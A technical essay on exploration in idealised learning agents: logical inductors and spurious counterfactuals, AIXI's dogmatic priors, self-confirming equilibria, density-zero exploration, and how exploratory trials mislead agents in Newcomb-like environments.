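Garrabrant showed that some logical inductor misleads the agent, but not how many others would. William_S, commenting on Garrabrant's post, asked whether a trader with most of the wealth represents the basic difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that logical inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so people often have to use something like a worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. Part of Eisenstat's reason was the "malignancy of the universal prior", the worry that a very broad prior gives weight to hypotheses that predict well until they can manipulate whoever relies on them.

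The enforcing trader could make the same bets without malice, if it expected familiar actions to yield what they yielded yesterday and unfamiliar ones to yield nothing. The agent can also be trapped without any trader defending the mistake. If the market begins with too low an estimate for 10, the contracts on 10 are void from the first day, so no trader profits by correcting the estimate. The estimate may still drift upwards and free the agent, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require this. The proof that the agent can stay wrong forever therefore needs the rich trader, and it doesn't show how often a typical inductor would keep an agent wrong.

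William_S also proposed a remedy in which, before each decision, new traders would enter the market with enough money to keep the probability of every action at or above some small ε. William_S hoped that the enforcing trader would then lose its wealth without the agent having to take every action with probability ε. Eisenstat did not see how this could work. A contract conditional on an action is void if the agent does something else, however high the market's probability for that action, so the enforcing trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the action.

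The new traders would also need new funds for as long as the agent went on outputting 5. If they buy shares to hold the price of "the agent outputs 10" at five cents and the agent outputs 5, they lose five cents per share to the seller, which could well be the enforcing trader.

Eisenstat had a better answer to this particular problem, which is to change how the inductor treats what it has already proved. Suppose its prices obey the rules of "and", "or" and "not" exactly, and it gives probability one to every sentence it has proved. Once it has proved "if the agent outputs 10, its utility is 1", it must give probability zero to the agent outputting 10 and getting any other utility. The expected utility given 10 is then exactly 1 whenever 10 has positive probability, and no trader can hold it lower. The proof changes the estimate without a trial, so the premise that only a trial can change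 it no longer holds.

Eisenstat added that the 5-and-10 problem is only an illustration. The cases that motivate using a logical inductor are those in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from experience instead. The robot, for example, can't prove that the street is safe, so there is no proof for the remedy to use.

### A prior that threatens punishment

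AIXI, the theoretical agent that spreads its belief over all computable environments and explores when it expects exploring to increase its reward, can get stuck in a similar way. It gives more prior weight to environments with shorter programs, and program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which works roughly like a programming language. Each environment takes AIXI's actions as input and returns probabilities for its observations and rewards. AIXI doesn't assign probabilities to its own actions, so it never divides by the probability of an action.

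*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy π, such as never crossing the street. Leike and Hutter start from any ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ, and add an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ. If the agent deviates, ν gives it zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. The new prior, called the dogmatic prior, gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, for a small number ε. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than one.)

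While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. The agent's belief in ν remains 1/(1+ε), and its belief in ξ remains ε/(1+ε). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a discounted average of future rewards. Deviating is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1+ε) < ε.

The agent follows π if doing so has an expected value above ε. With ε = 0.01, it is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell.

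Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any option with a positive expected reward. Its estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, so the robot with a dogmatic prior learns the true value of waiting but never learns anything about crossing.

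*Musings on Exploration* compares the dogmatic prior to the enforcing trader, and the mechanisms match closely. A trader loses wealth only when its bets settle, and a hypothesis loses weight only when it predicts what happens worse than its competitors do. Both are wrong only about actions the agent avoids. But Leike and Hutter's result applies to an agent that already accounts for the value of information. Rothschild's learner gives up on an action after disappointing trials, whereas AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never try it. Foresight contributes to the problem, because a threat of later punishment can't deter AIXI if it cares only about the next reward. In that case, it does succeed at predicting sequences.

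Leike and Hutter consider the Turing machines behind such a prior unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that a natural machine be able to run any program written for a standard machine with only a few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 meets this requirement, since it needs just seven. One could also require that the standard machine be able to imitate the natural one with few extra bits, but the dogmatic machine meets this requirement too if π is simple, as "always wait" is. Both requirements also leave open which machine is the standard.

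*Musings on Exploration* is more optimistic. It argues that a world in which some harmless action brings disaster needs an extra law of physics for that action alone, so a prior that favours simple worlds gives it less probability. For the false fear to persist, the agent must also be unable to distinguish that world from a harmless one except by trying the action. Leike and Hutter's ν meets this condition by design, but many ordinary fears do not, because the agent can check them against what it knows about similar things. This is a good reason to expect most false fears to fade, but it doesn't help with a dogmatic prior, which gives the extra law high probability from the start.

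In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get back from wherever its actions have led it, so no such threat of hell can be true. If the prior covers only ergodic environments with a finite number of fully observable situations, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on, its policy approaches the best possible one.

### Superstitions in equilibrium

When several agents interact, what each one learns about an action also depends on how the others respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are exactly correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relaxes the second condition, so that beliefs need to be correct only about what happens when everybody plays as usual. Players may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes, and different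 players may be wrong in different ways. Since no one sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, they can keep playing the same way indefinitely. Levine and Fudenberg cite Rothschild's result as a reason to think that ordinary learning could lead to a self-confirming equilibrium.

The same two economists later called these false beliefs superstitions. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the example of two countries that compete for two units of foreign investment. Under a monopoly, such as a patent, each unit is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the investor. Under competition, each unit is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor. An international agency that cares about the total should therefore prefer competition, which yields 4 per unit, to monopoly, which yields 3.

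Both countries normally grant monopolies, and the investor puts one unit in each. One time in ten, one of the two governments refuses, and the investor moves both units to the other country. The agency's statisticians find from the records that welfare is zero in countries without monopolies and averages 3.3 in countries with them. (That is Fudenberg and Levine's figure; counting each country separately gives about 3.2.) So the agency keeps the monopolies. If it abolished them in both countries, the investor would have no better place to go and would continue to invest, and each country would have a welfare of 4.

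The agency has accurate data about countries without monopolies, but only from countries that refused alone, and it needs to know what happens when both refuse. If each government refused independently one time in ten, both would refuse one time in a hundred, and the records would slowly accumulate such cases. The agency could also work out that the investor would stay, without using the records, if it knew what the investor gains from each arrangement.

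Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the mistake the economist Robert Lucas warned about, in which a government adopts a bad policy because a relationship in past data looks permanent. In their example, a ruler takes one unit of a four-unit harvest in peacetime and all four in wartime. The peasants plant anyway, because the chance of peace makes it worthwhile. A statistician notices that high taxes bring in four times as much and recommends them for every year. The peasants then stop planting and the revenue falls to zero, so the ruler finds out the advice was wrong.

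Superstitions can prevent an action or prompt one, and which kind does more harm depends on how patient the players are. With impatient players, the preventing kind can last indefinitely and does more harm. Patient players experiment enough to discover many such mistakes, and the bad policies they try can then do more harm overall than their delay in trying good ones. But even very patient players may test only moves one step away from normal play. A false belief about what would happen two or more steps away can survive because players are rarely in a position to test it.

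## Exploration steps in logical induction

An agent can escape such traps by sometimes taking an action it estimates to be worse. An exploration step is a clause in the agent's program that makes it take an action for a reason other than the action's estimated value. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least a small fixed probability ε. A deterministic program has no source of randomness, but an agent with a logical inductor can use the inductor's uncertainty about the agent's own output instead. Garrabrant presented a series of programs that work this way in a short talk in 2020.

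### Coins made from self-prediction

Write A_n for the agent's output in round n, and P_n(A_n = left) for the inductor's price that day for the sentence "the agent outputs left". The simplest program does the opposite of what this price forecasts. It is the fair coin from the first section, which outputs left if the price is below one half and right otherwise. Replacing one half by another number p gives a biased coin:

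```
if P_n(A_n = left) < p:     output left
otherwise:                  output right
```

With p = 0.8, the price converges to 80 cents, because traders could profit without limit if it stayed clearly above or below that. Garrabrant finds most of his proofs about such programs by assuming that a probability doesn't converge as claimed and asking how someone who could see the prices would make money from that.

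The coin is an imperfect substitute for a random one. The theorems guarantee that the share of rounds with output left comes arbitrarily close to p infinitely often, but it may move away from p in between. The program might output left a million times in a row, as long as no efficient trader could have predicted it. A stronger theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the share does converge to p on rounds spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each result before the next one. The coin is random only to the traders in that market and to reasoners with no more computing power than they have, since anyone with enough power to calculate the price exactly can predict every output.

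### The optimiser and the exploring optimiser

Garrabrant's next program tries to win a game. Write W_n for "the agent wins round n". The program is the basic decision rule for two actions:

```
if P_n(W_n | A_n = left) > P_n(W_n | A_n = right):   output left
otherwise:                                           output right
```

In the example game, left always wins and right wins half the time. The agent should choose left, but whether it does depends on the inductor. An enforcing trader, which keeps an action looking bad without ever losing money on it, can hold the probability of winning given left near zero. The market correctly puts the probability of winning given right at about one half, so the agent chooses right every time and wins half its rounds.

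To fix this, Garrabrant adds two clauses that use the biased coin:

```
if P_n(A_n = left) < ε:                                   output left
else if P_n(A_n = right) < ε:                             output right
else if P_n(W_n | A_n = left) > P_n(W_n | A_n = right):   output left
otherwise:                                                output right
```

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent starts in the trap. The last two lines alone would make it always go right, so traders sell shares of "the agent outputs left" and their price falls. Once the price drops below a cent, the first line makes the agent go left. The price can't settle clearly above a cent, because the agent would then never go left, or clearly below, because the agent would then always go left. So it settles at about a cent, and the agent goes left in about one round out of a hundred. The agent wins each of those rounds, and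 the contracts on winning given left pay out. When their price rises above that of the contracts on winning given right, the agent switches to left, and the second line then makes it go right in about one round out of a hundred.

From then on, the agent's share of wins is

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · ½ = 1 − ε/2,

or 99.5% for ε = 0.01. The other half a percent is the permanent cost of exploring.

Garrabrant had made the same repair in 2017 to the agent that outputs 5 or 10. With exploration, it converges to outputting 10 in all but an ε share of rounds. More precisely, he claimed that the "lower density" of 5 is at most ε, meaning that the share of rounds with output 5 keeps returning to ε or below, or at least arbitrarily close to it. The 99.5% figure needs the same qualification, because the self-made coin may produce long runs.

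Exploration also takes up a larger share of rounds as the number of actions grows. An agent with fifty options that takes each at least 1% of the time takes options other than the best one in at least 49% of its rounds. It can choose a smaller ε, but then it takes longer to find out that it was wrong.

### Copying the winner

The program that interested Garrabrant most keeps the exploration clauses but replaces the comparison of winning chances. The agent asks what it probably did, given that it won, and copies the answer:

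```
if P_n(A_n = left) < ε:                            output left
else if P_n(A_n = right) < ε:                      output right
else if P_n(A_n = left) < P_n(A_n = left | W_n):   output left
otherwise:                                         output right
```

The third line is the biased coin again, with p replaced by the probability that the agent went left given that it won. Suppose the agent goes left with probability x. In the example game, the probability that it went left given a win is

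x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

If x is one half, 2x/(1 + x) is two thirds. Copying two thirds gives four fifths, then eight ninths, with the odds of left doubling each time. The program compares the price with its own conditional version on a single day, so the price can only settle where copying leaves it unchanged, rather than drifting towards left in these steps. The equation x = 2x/(1 + x) has only the solutions 0 and 1, and the exploration clauses keep x between ε and 1 − ε. The agent therefore ends up going left with probability 1 − ε, like the exploring optimiser.

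Bayes' theorem shows that the agreement extends beyond this game. The probability of left given a win is P(left) · P(win | left) / P(win). This is greater than P(left) exactly when winning is more likely given left than overall, and therefore more likely given left than given right. When prices are coherent, the two programs make the same comparison in every round.

For the same reason, copying does not protect against the enforcing trader. If the market believes that left never wins, it also believes that a winning agent never went left. Daniel Filan asked whether the copying program would converge more slowly. Garrabrant wasn't sure, but guessed that it would, only because the program is more complicated and the inductor therefore needs longer to form good beliefs about it.

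### How exploration bankrupts the enforcing trader

Suppose the enforcing trader starts with $1,000 and has to sell ten contracts on "winning given left" in every round to hold their price near zero. Without exploration, these contracts are void and the trader keeps its money. If the agent goes left in 1% of rounds, the trader loses about $10 each time, or ten cents per round on average, and runs out of money after about 10,000 rounds. In practice it would probably run out sooner, because the money goes to rivals who bet that left wins, and as they get richer, the trader has to sell more contracts to hold the price down. If ε were 0.001, the trader would last about ten times as long, but the agent would eventually win 99.95% of its rounds.

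This argument requires the agent to go left in the rounds on which the enforcing trader bets. It would fail if the trader could bet only on an infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out and in which the agent never goes left. With a constant ε, no such set exists. The agent goes left whenever the price of "the agent outputs left" is below ε, so in every round of such a set the price would have to be at least ε. A trader could then sell one share, wait for the sentence to turn out false, keep the ε, and sell another, without ever risking more than a dollar. Its profit would have no limit, which the logical induction criterion forbids.

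The set may even depend on prices. For example, it could be the set of rounds on which the contract on winning given left is too cheap. The agent must go left infinitely often on those rounds too, so a rival who buys the contract there gets paid repeatedly, and the price cannot stay too low.

#### Why the agent has to take the action

Exploration is needed for more than preventing division by zero, though one commenter on Garrabrant's talk thought that any positive ε would be enough from a logical point of view, and found it strange that the agent might have to try the action. A positive price for the action only makes the ratio defined. As Eisenstat objected to William_S's remedy, contracts on the action are still void if the agent does something else, so nobody loses money when the ratio is wrong.

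After the talk, Ben Pace objected that it seemed a shame to need a rule where the agent pretends it will sometimes take an action it probably never will. Garrabrant answered that the agent isn't pretending, since it does take the action with probability ε. He agreed that the rule was "pretty awful", but thought exploration was the best way known to deal with spurious counterfactuals. Stuart Armstrong suggested that probability theory already had solutions, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A logical inductor supplies prices rather than a list of hypotheses to draw from, so the method doesn't apply directly.

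#### Why the market must not see it coming

The essay *Predictable Exploration* adds that trials do not guarantee good estimates if the inductor can easily predict when they will happen. Suppose the agent went left on every hundredth round instead of using the self-made coin. It would explore just as often, but traders would soon learn the schedule. On the other 99 rounds, the price of "the agent goes left" would fall towards zero. An enforcing trader could bet against left only on those rounds and never lose money.

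Self-prediction avoids this because the agent explores whenever the market becomes confident that it won't. But the agent then learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when others can foresee the action.

### How fast exploration can fade

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps taking worse actions forever, even after it has learned which action is best. If actions have only short-term effects, it is better for the probability of exploring to fall towards zero, so that the agent's choices become optimal in the limit. If a single trial can do permanent harm, even very rare exploration may be too much. But if exploration fades too quickly, it does not bankrupt the enforcing trader.

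Suppose for now that the agent explores at random, with probability ε_n in round n. The expected number of trials is then the sum of these probabilities. The table compares three rates at which ε_n could fall, to show how fast is too fast.

| Probability of exploring in round n | Expected trials in the first million rounds | Expected trials in all rounds | Expected trials in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, … |
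|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | no limit | no limit |
| 2^−n | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1/n | 14 | no limit | 1 |

If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on round n, it does almost all its exploring at the beginning. The expected number of exploration steps after round 10 is only about 0.001. An enforcing trader with enough money to cover a few losses will therefore almost certainly never go bankrupt.

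Exploring with probability 1/n in round n looks much better than exploring at a constant rate. The probability falls to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. In the example game, once the agent has learned that left is better, exploring right 14 times in a million rounds loses it about 7 wins, compared with 5,000 at the constant rate. An enforcing trader that bets against left in every round still loses money without limit, though very slowly.

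However, the trader could bet only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of trials in those rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1, so a trader that can afford a few losses can expect to keep left looking bad in those rounds forever. This would matter a great deal if the agent played for large prizes in those rounds and small ones in the rest. The logical induction criterion doesn't require an inductor to apply what it has learned in the other rounds, as a sensible person would, when an efficient program can distinguish the two kinds of round.

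### Three traders and a sparse set of days

The agent explores when a price drops below a threshold, rather than at random, and traders can influence prices. In the discussion after his talk, Garrabrant described an inductor in which this influence stops exploration altogether on a sparse set of days. The agent's threshold in round n is 1/n, and the days are given by some fast-growing function, here taken to be the powers of two.

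The inductor contains three special traders. The first has almost all the money and keeps the expected utility given left at zero on the chosen days. The second buys shares of "the agent outputs left" on those days to keep their price just above 1/n, so that the exploration clause doesn't trigger. The third keeps the expected utility given right very slightly above zero, so that the agent prefers right.

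On each of these days, the price of left is above the threshold, so the agent does not explore. It compares zero with a value slightly above zero and goes right. The contracts on left are void, so the rich trader loses nothing.

The trader that props up the price of left buys shares that turn out to be worthless. It buys one share on each chosen day, at prices slightly above 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it spends little more than a dollar in total. Rivals can't easily force it to buy huge numbers of shares, because anyone who sells a share of left for a fraction of a cent risks having to pay a dollar for it. The trader that supports right may lose money if right is worth nothing, but it can also keep its total loss finite by making the margin above zero smaller each time. The left–right game doesn't need this trader, because the market's probability of winning given right is already one half.

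The attack is therefore worse than it appears from the table. Random exploration would give an average of one trial on the chosen days, but an agent that uses thresholds and prices to decide when to explore may never explore on those days.

Making exploration fade more slowly doesn't help, as long as an efficient program can compute the rate. Suppose the threshold on day n is 1/log₂ n, which is still about 5% on day one million. The traders can use days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. The thresholds on those days are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. For any such rate that falls to zero, the traders can find days sparse enough to keep their total loss finite. The strategy fails against a constant ε, because the trader that props up the price of left would lose ε per share on every chosen day, however rare those days were.

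### Density-zero exploration

Garrabrant solves this by making the agent explore infinitely often on every set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, while the overall probability of exploring falls to zero. He calls this density-zero exploration because the share of exploring rounds tends to zero.

The scheme gives each efficiently computable infinite set X of rounds a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. To find such weights, one can spread probability over all programs that provably run in polynomial time. If round n is the kth member of X, then X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring in that round. If round n is not in X, then X contributes nothing. The total is

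ε_n = Σ p(X) · X_n,

where X_n is 1/k if n is the kth member of X and 0 if it isn't a member.

Suppose the set of all rounds has weight 1/2 and the set of rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on has weight 1/4. Round 1,024 is the 1,024th member of the first set and the tenth member of the second, so the two sets contribute 1/2,048 + 1/40, or about 2.5%. For round 1,023, they contribute only about 0.05%. The agent explores much more in rounds that belong to a sparse but simple set, which are exactly the rounds where the three traders would otherwise have been safe.

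The scheme has to meet two requirements. One is that the exploration probabilities on every efficiently computable set X add up to infinity. They are at least p(X), p(X)/2, p(X)/3 and so on, so their sum is at least p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite because p(X) is positive. A trader that props up the price of an action on X to stop the agent from exploring it there therefore has to spend an unlimited amount.

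ε_n must also fall to zero. For any small δ > 0, finitely many of the sets have a total weight of at least 1 − δ/2. The remaining sets together contribute at most δ/2 in any round, because X_n is never more than 1. Each of the finitely many sets contributes an amount that shrinks toward zero, because its later members have larger k. After some round, these contributions add up to less than δ/2, so ε_n stays below δ.

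Traders can also use current and past prices to choose their rounds, so strictly speaking the list should include sets that an efficient program can pick out given the prices. The agent can handle these the same way, because it can read the prices too.

*Musings on Exploration* compares the scheme to a method for Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent moving between situations. That method also tries actions that have had low probability, and the number of these trials grows roughly logarithmically with time. The comparison fits the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which also grows logarithmically, but a logarithmic number of trials is much more informative in the usual bandit problem. There, an action's rewards have the same distribution in every round, so a trial in any round is evidence about all of them. A logical inductor may treat each simple set of rounds as a separate case,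 so the agent needs infinitely many trials in each.

### How long the guarantee takes

The expected number of trials among the first K members of a set with weight p(X) is at least p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). This bound reaches one when the sum in brackets reaches 1/p(X). Because the sum grows logarithmically with K, the K required grows exponentially with 1/p(X).

| Weight of the set | Members before the set's own contribution adds up to one expected trial |
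|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | about 12,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁴³ |

Other sets that overlap with X also contribute trials, so the agent may explore earlier, but this isn't guaranteed. A weight of 0.01 is also high, given that infinitely many sets share a total weight of 1. One trial doesn't bankrupt a rich trader, and the expected number of trials reaches two only after about 4 × 10⁸⁶ members of X.

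Part of the problem is the choice of 1/k. Any sequence that falls to zero and has an infinite sum would meet both requirements. With 1/√k, the expected number of trials in a set with weight 0.01 would reach one after about 2,600 members. But the agent would explore more overall. If the set of all rounds had weight 1/2, it alone would produce about 1,000 trials in the first million rounds, compared with 7 with 1/k.

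The slower sequence doesn't help much with complicated sets either. Suppose a set's weight halves with every extra bit in the program that picks it out, so a set with a 100-bit program has weight 2^−100. Even with 1/√k, the wait would last for about 4 × 10⁵⁹ members of that set. A hundred bits is less than thirteen characters of text, so most patterns a person would think of need longer programs.

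### When results arrive late

The claim that the agent keeps exploring on every simple set may have another weakness. The proof of the claim supposes that the agent stops exploring some action on X. The agent explores whenever the action's price falls below the threshold, so from some point on, the price at the kth member of X would have to be at least p(X)/k. A trader could then sell a share of the action at each member and earn at least p(X) times the sum of 1/k, which grows without bound.

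This works if the trader learns the result at each member before the next one comes. Suppose instead that the result at the kth member arrives only at the 2kth. A trader that sells a share at every member then accumulates unsettled shares. By the thousandth member, it has about 500, and it would owe about $500 if the agent had explored each time. This possible loss grows without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market as the criterion defines it. If the trader waits for each result before selling again, it can sell only at members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The prices there may add up to as little as 2p(X), so its profit is limited. Neither strategy shows that the agent must keep exploring.

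If ε is constant, slow results do not cause this problem. The trader earns at least ε on each sale, so its profit grows without limit however long it waits between sales.

The researcher who raised this difficulty still expected the agent to explore infinitely often on every such set, but found that the obvious proof failed. They later noted that the problem disappears under a mild assumption about how late the results can be. In the example, let B contain the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, … members of X. An efficient program can also pick out B, so B has its own weight p(B), and its jth member gets an exploration probability of at least p(B)/j. The patient trader, who sells only at members of B, would then earn at least p(B) times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. The agent must therefore explore infinitely often on B, and also on X, because X contains B.

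The assumption is that some sequence of rounds f(1), f(2), f(3), ... is spaced widely enough that each round's result arrives by about the time of the next round in the sequence. A program must also be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues call such an f a deferral function, and their theorem about unbiased prices uses the same condition. Because the time limit depends on f(n) rather than n, f can grow extremely fast, so the condition allows very long delays. It fails if the agent never learns the results or if the delays grow faster than any such function.

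Late results still make the wait longer. The proof now relies on trials in B, whose weight may be much smaller than that of X. Each member of B is also twice as far along in X as the one before. If B has a weight of 0.001, that weight alone adds up to one expected trial only after about 10⁴³⁴ members of B.

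## Why an exploratory trial can give the wrong answer

An exploration step shows the agent what happens when it takes an action at random, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the action on purpose. It can learn this from the trial only if the action has the same results either way. For the robot on the empty street it does, since whether a car comes doesn't depend on why the robot crosses.

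The assumption can fail when the environment contains a predictor, a part whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's action. An exploration step is harder to forecast than a habit because the self-made coin is designed to be unpredictable. The agent therefore learns how the predictor responds to a habit with occasional surprises, which may be very different from how the predictor would respond to a new habit.

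Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they behave the same around it either way, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But once many such cars drive carefully every day, people learn that they can cut them off. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment could not have revealed this, because the harm comes from other drivers' expectations of the car, which a single day's driving barely changes.

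### A payoff that depends on the forecast

Garrabrant built this problem into his game with the outputs 5 and 10. In the new version, the agent receives the number it outputs, plus 100 times the probability that the market gave to its outputting 5:

U_n = A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5).

This is essentially Newcomb's Problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent, because both use the same prices. The numbers are illustrative, and Garrabrant divides them by 1,000 to keep utilities small. The table gives the results for an agent that uses epsilon-exploration with ε = 0.01.

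| Usual output | Price of "the agent outputs 5" | Utility when it outputs 5 | Utility when it outputs 10 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |

Whichever number the agent usually outputs, outputting 10 earns 5 more than outputting 5. An agent that usually outputs 5 will notice that its rare trials of 10 earn more, and switch. The price of "the agent outputs 5" then falls from 99 cents to one cent, and the agent's average earnings fall from 104.05 to 10.95. From then on, its rare trials of 5 earn 6, while outputting 10 earns 11, so it never switches back.

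No enforcing trader is at work here. The contracts on both actions settle regularly, and the conditional expectations are accurate. They just don't measure the effect of a change of habit. If the agent outputs 5 with probability x and the market knows this, the average utility is

5x + 10(1 − x) + 100x = 10 + 95x.

Raising x from 0 to 1 therefore gains 95, while each trial shows a loss of 5. The trials don't measure the 100 that comes from the forecast, because the price is the same whether or not the agent explores. An agent that tossed a fair coin every round would average 57.5, more than five times what this agent ends up with. Its results would still show taking 10 ahead by 5.

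A better predictor would change the result. If it foresaw every exploration step, a trial of 5 would earn 105 and the agent would learn to output 5. Foreseeing more than about one in twenty would be enough, because an agent that usually outputs 10 loses 5 by trying 5 but gains almost 100 whenever the predictor foresees the trial.

### Imitators and hitchhikers

Garrabrant expected the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an imitator with about as much computing power as the agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The imitator cooperates with the same probability that it assigns to the agent cooperating.

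If the agent cooperates 99% of the time, so does the imitator, and the agent earns 2.98 on average. When the agent explores by defecting, it surprises the imitator and earns 1 more than it would by cooperating. So the agent learns to defect, the imitator comes to expect this and defects too, and the agent's average falls to 1.02.

A predictor can also prevent a trial. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. In a repeated version, a traveller who gets no lift loses a lot of utility but survives to play the next round. Suppose the driver predicts perfectly, and an agent that has always paid decides to explore by refusing the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent behind. Since the agent never reaches town to carry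 out its plan, the plan stays in place and the driver leaves it behind in every later round. This problem is called stuck exploration.

The agent can avoid getting stuck by using the round number to decide when to explore, for example by planning to refuse in a pseudorandom 1% of rounds. It then spends those rounds in the desert and the others in town. It always pays in town, so it never observes what happens if it refuses there, however often it plans to. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence might infer from this pattern that something is predicting it. AIXI, whose model of the world doesn't include its own choices, could not infer this directly.

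If the driver makes occasional mistakes, the agent sometimes gets to refuse, but the result misleads it. Suppose the driver mistakenly gives a lift one time in a hundred when the traveller will refuse to pay. An agent that plans to refuse in 1% of rounds then refuses in town about once in 10,000 rounds, and keeps the fare each time. Refusing looks better than paying if the agent considers only what happens in town. If it therefore always refuses, it will spend 99% of its rounds in the desert.

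### What a learner can settle on

The self-driving car is one case of a more general result about value-based reinforcement learning. Here, a program estimates the reward from each action, updates that estimate whenever it takes the action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues let the reward depend both on the action and directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the program picks its actions.

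They call a policy ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's Problem, an agent takes one box with probability x. Taking one box gives a reward of 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing, and taking both gives 5 more in either case. An agent gets 10 if it always takes one box and 5 if it always takes both. But always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 if it took both. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, and in Garrabrant's game it is to always output 10.

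Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a learner converges to is ratifiable, meaning that no other action is better when the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the probability of taking an action without the highest estimate falls to zero, and that the estimates become accurate for the policy the learner converges to. If another action were better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from the policy. In their version of Newcomb's Problem, the best policy is not ratifiable, so the learner cannot converge to it.

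Continued exploration is part of the reason. If the learner stops trying some actions, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The theorem then requires only that all the actions in its policy earn the same amount, which is always true of a policy with a single action. A learner that stops exploring when its policy is to take one box can therefore keep earning 10.

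Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects the agent to be. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A learner with epsilon-exploration can't converge to this policy because it always strongly favours one city. While it favours Damascus, Death waits there and its exploratory trips to Aleppo go well, so it switches to Aleppo, and Death follows. With ε = 0.01, it earns about 0.2 on average whichever city it favours.

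A learner can do better if its choice becomes gradually more random as its estimates get closer together. In simulations of a slightly altered Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues found that such learners reliably reached the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and learning pushes these learners away from that mix whenever they get close to it.

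These examples are deliberately extreme. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the agent's policy. Even when the dependence is strong, value-based learners sometimes do well. For example, some learn to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability against an opponent who knows their policy.

The same limit appears in performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change in response to the deployed policy. A common method is to deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one, and repeat. In Garrabrant's game, this method would treat the current price as fixed and choose 10 every time. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing work of this kind aims at policies that are stable but suboptimal, and studies how to reach the optimal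 one.

Bell and colleagues mention that an agent could in principle avoid the problem by learning the value of whole policies instead. In Garrabrant's game, it might output 5 with probability 0.2 until the price adjusted, and then with probability 0.4. Its average would rise from 29 to 48, so it would learn that outputting 5 more often is better. But there are far more policies than actions, and each needs a long test. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical the approach is.

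In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that maximises its expected reward under the worst of a set of hypotheses. They report that it picks the optimal strategy in Newcomb's Problem. Their program is a proof of concept for problems with a single situation and finitely many outcomes. The agent also uses a model of the type of environment it is in, which an agent that learns only from trials would have to discover.

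### Whether the agent is making a mistake

A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by what it causes, can reply that the trials give the right answer. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an action a as

U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The weights P(K) are the same for every action. In Garrabrant's game, each K includes a price for "the agent outputs 5". Outputting 10 earns 5 more at every price, so it has the higher value whatever the agent believes about the price.

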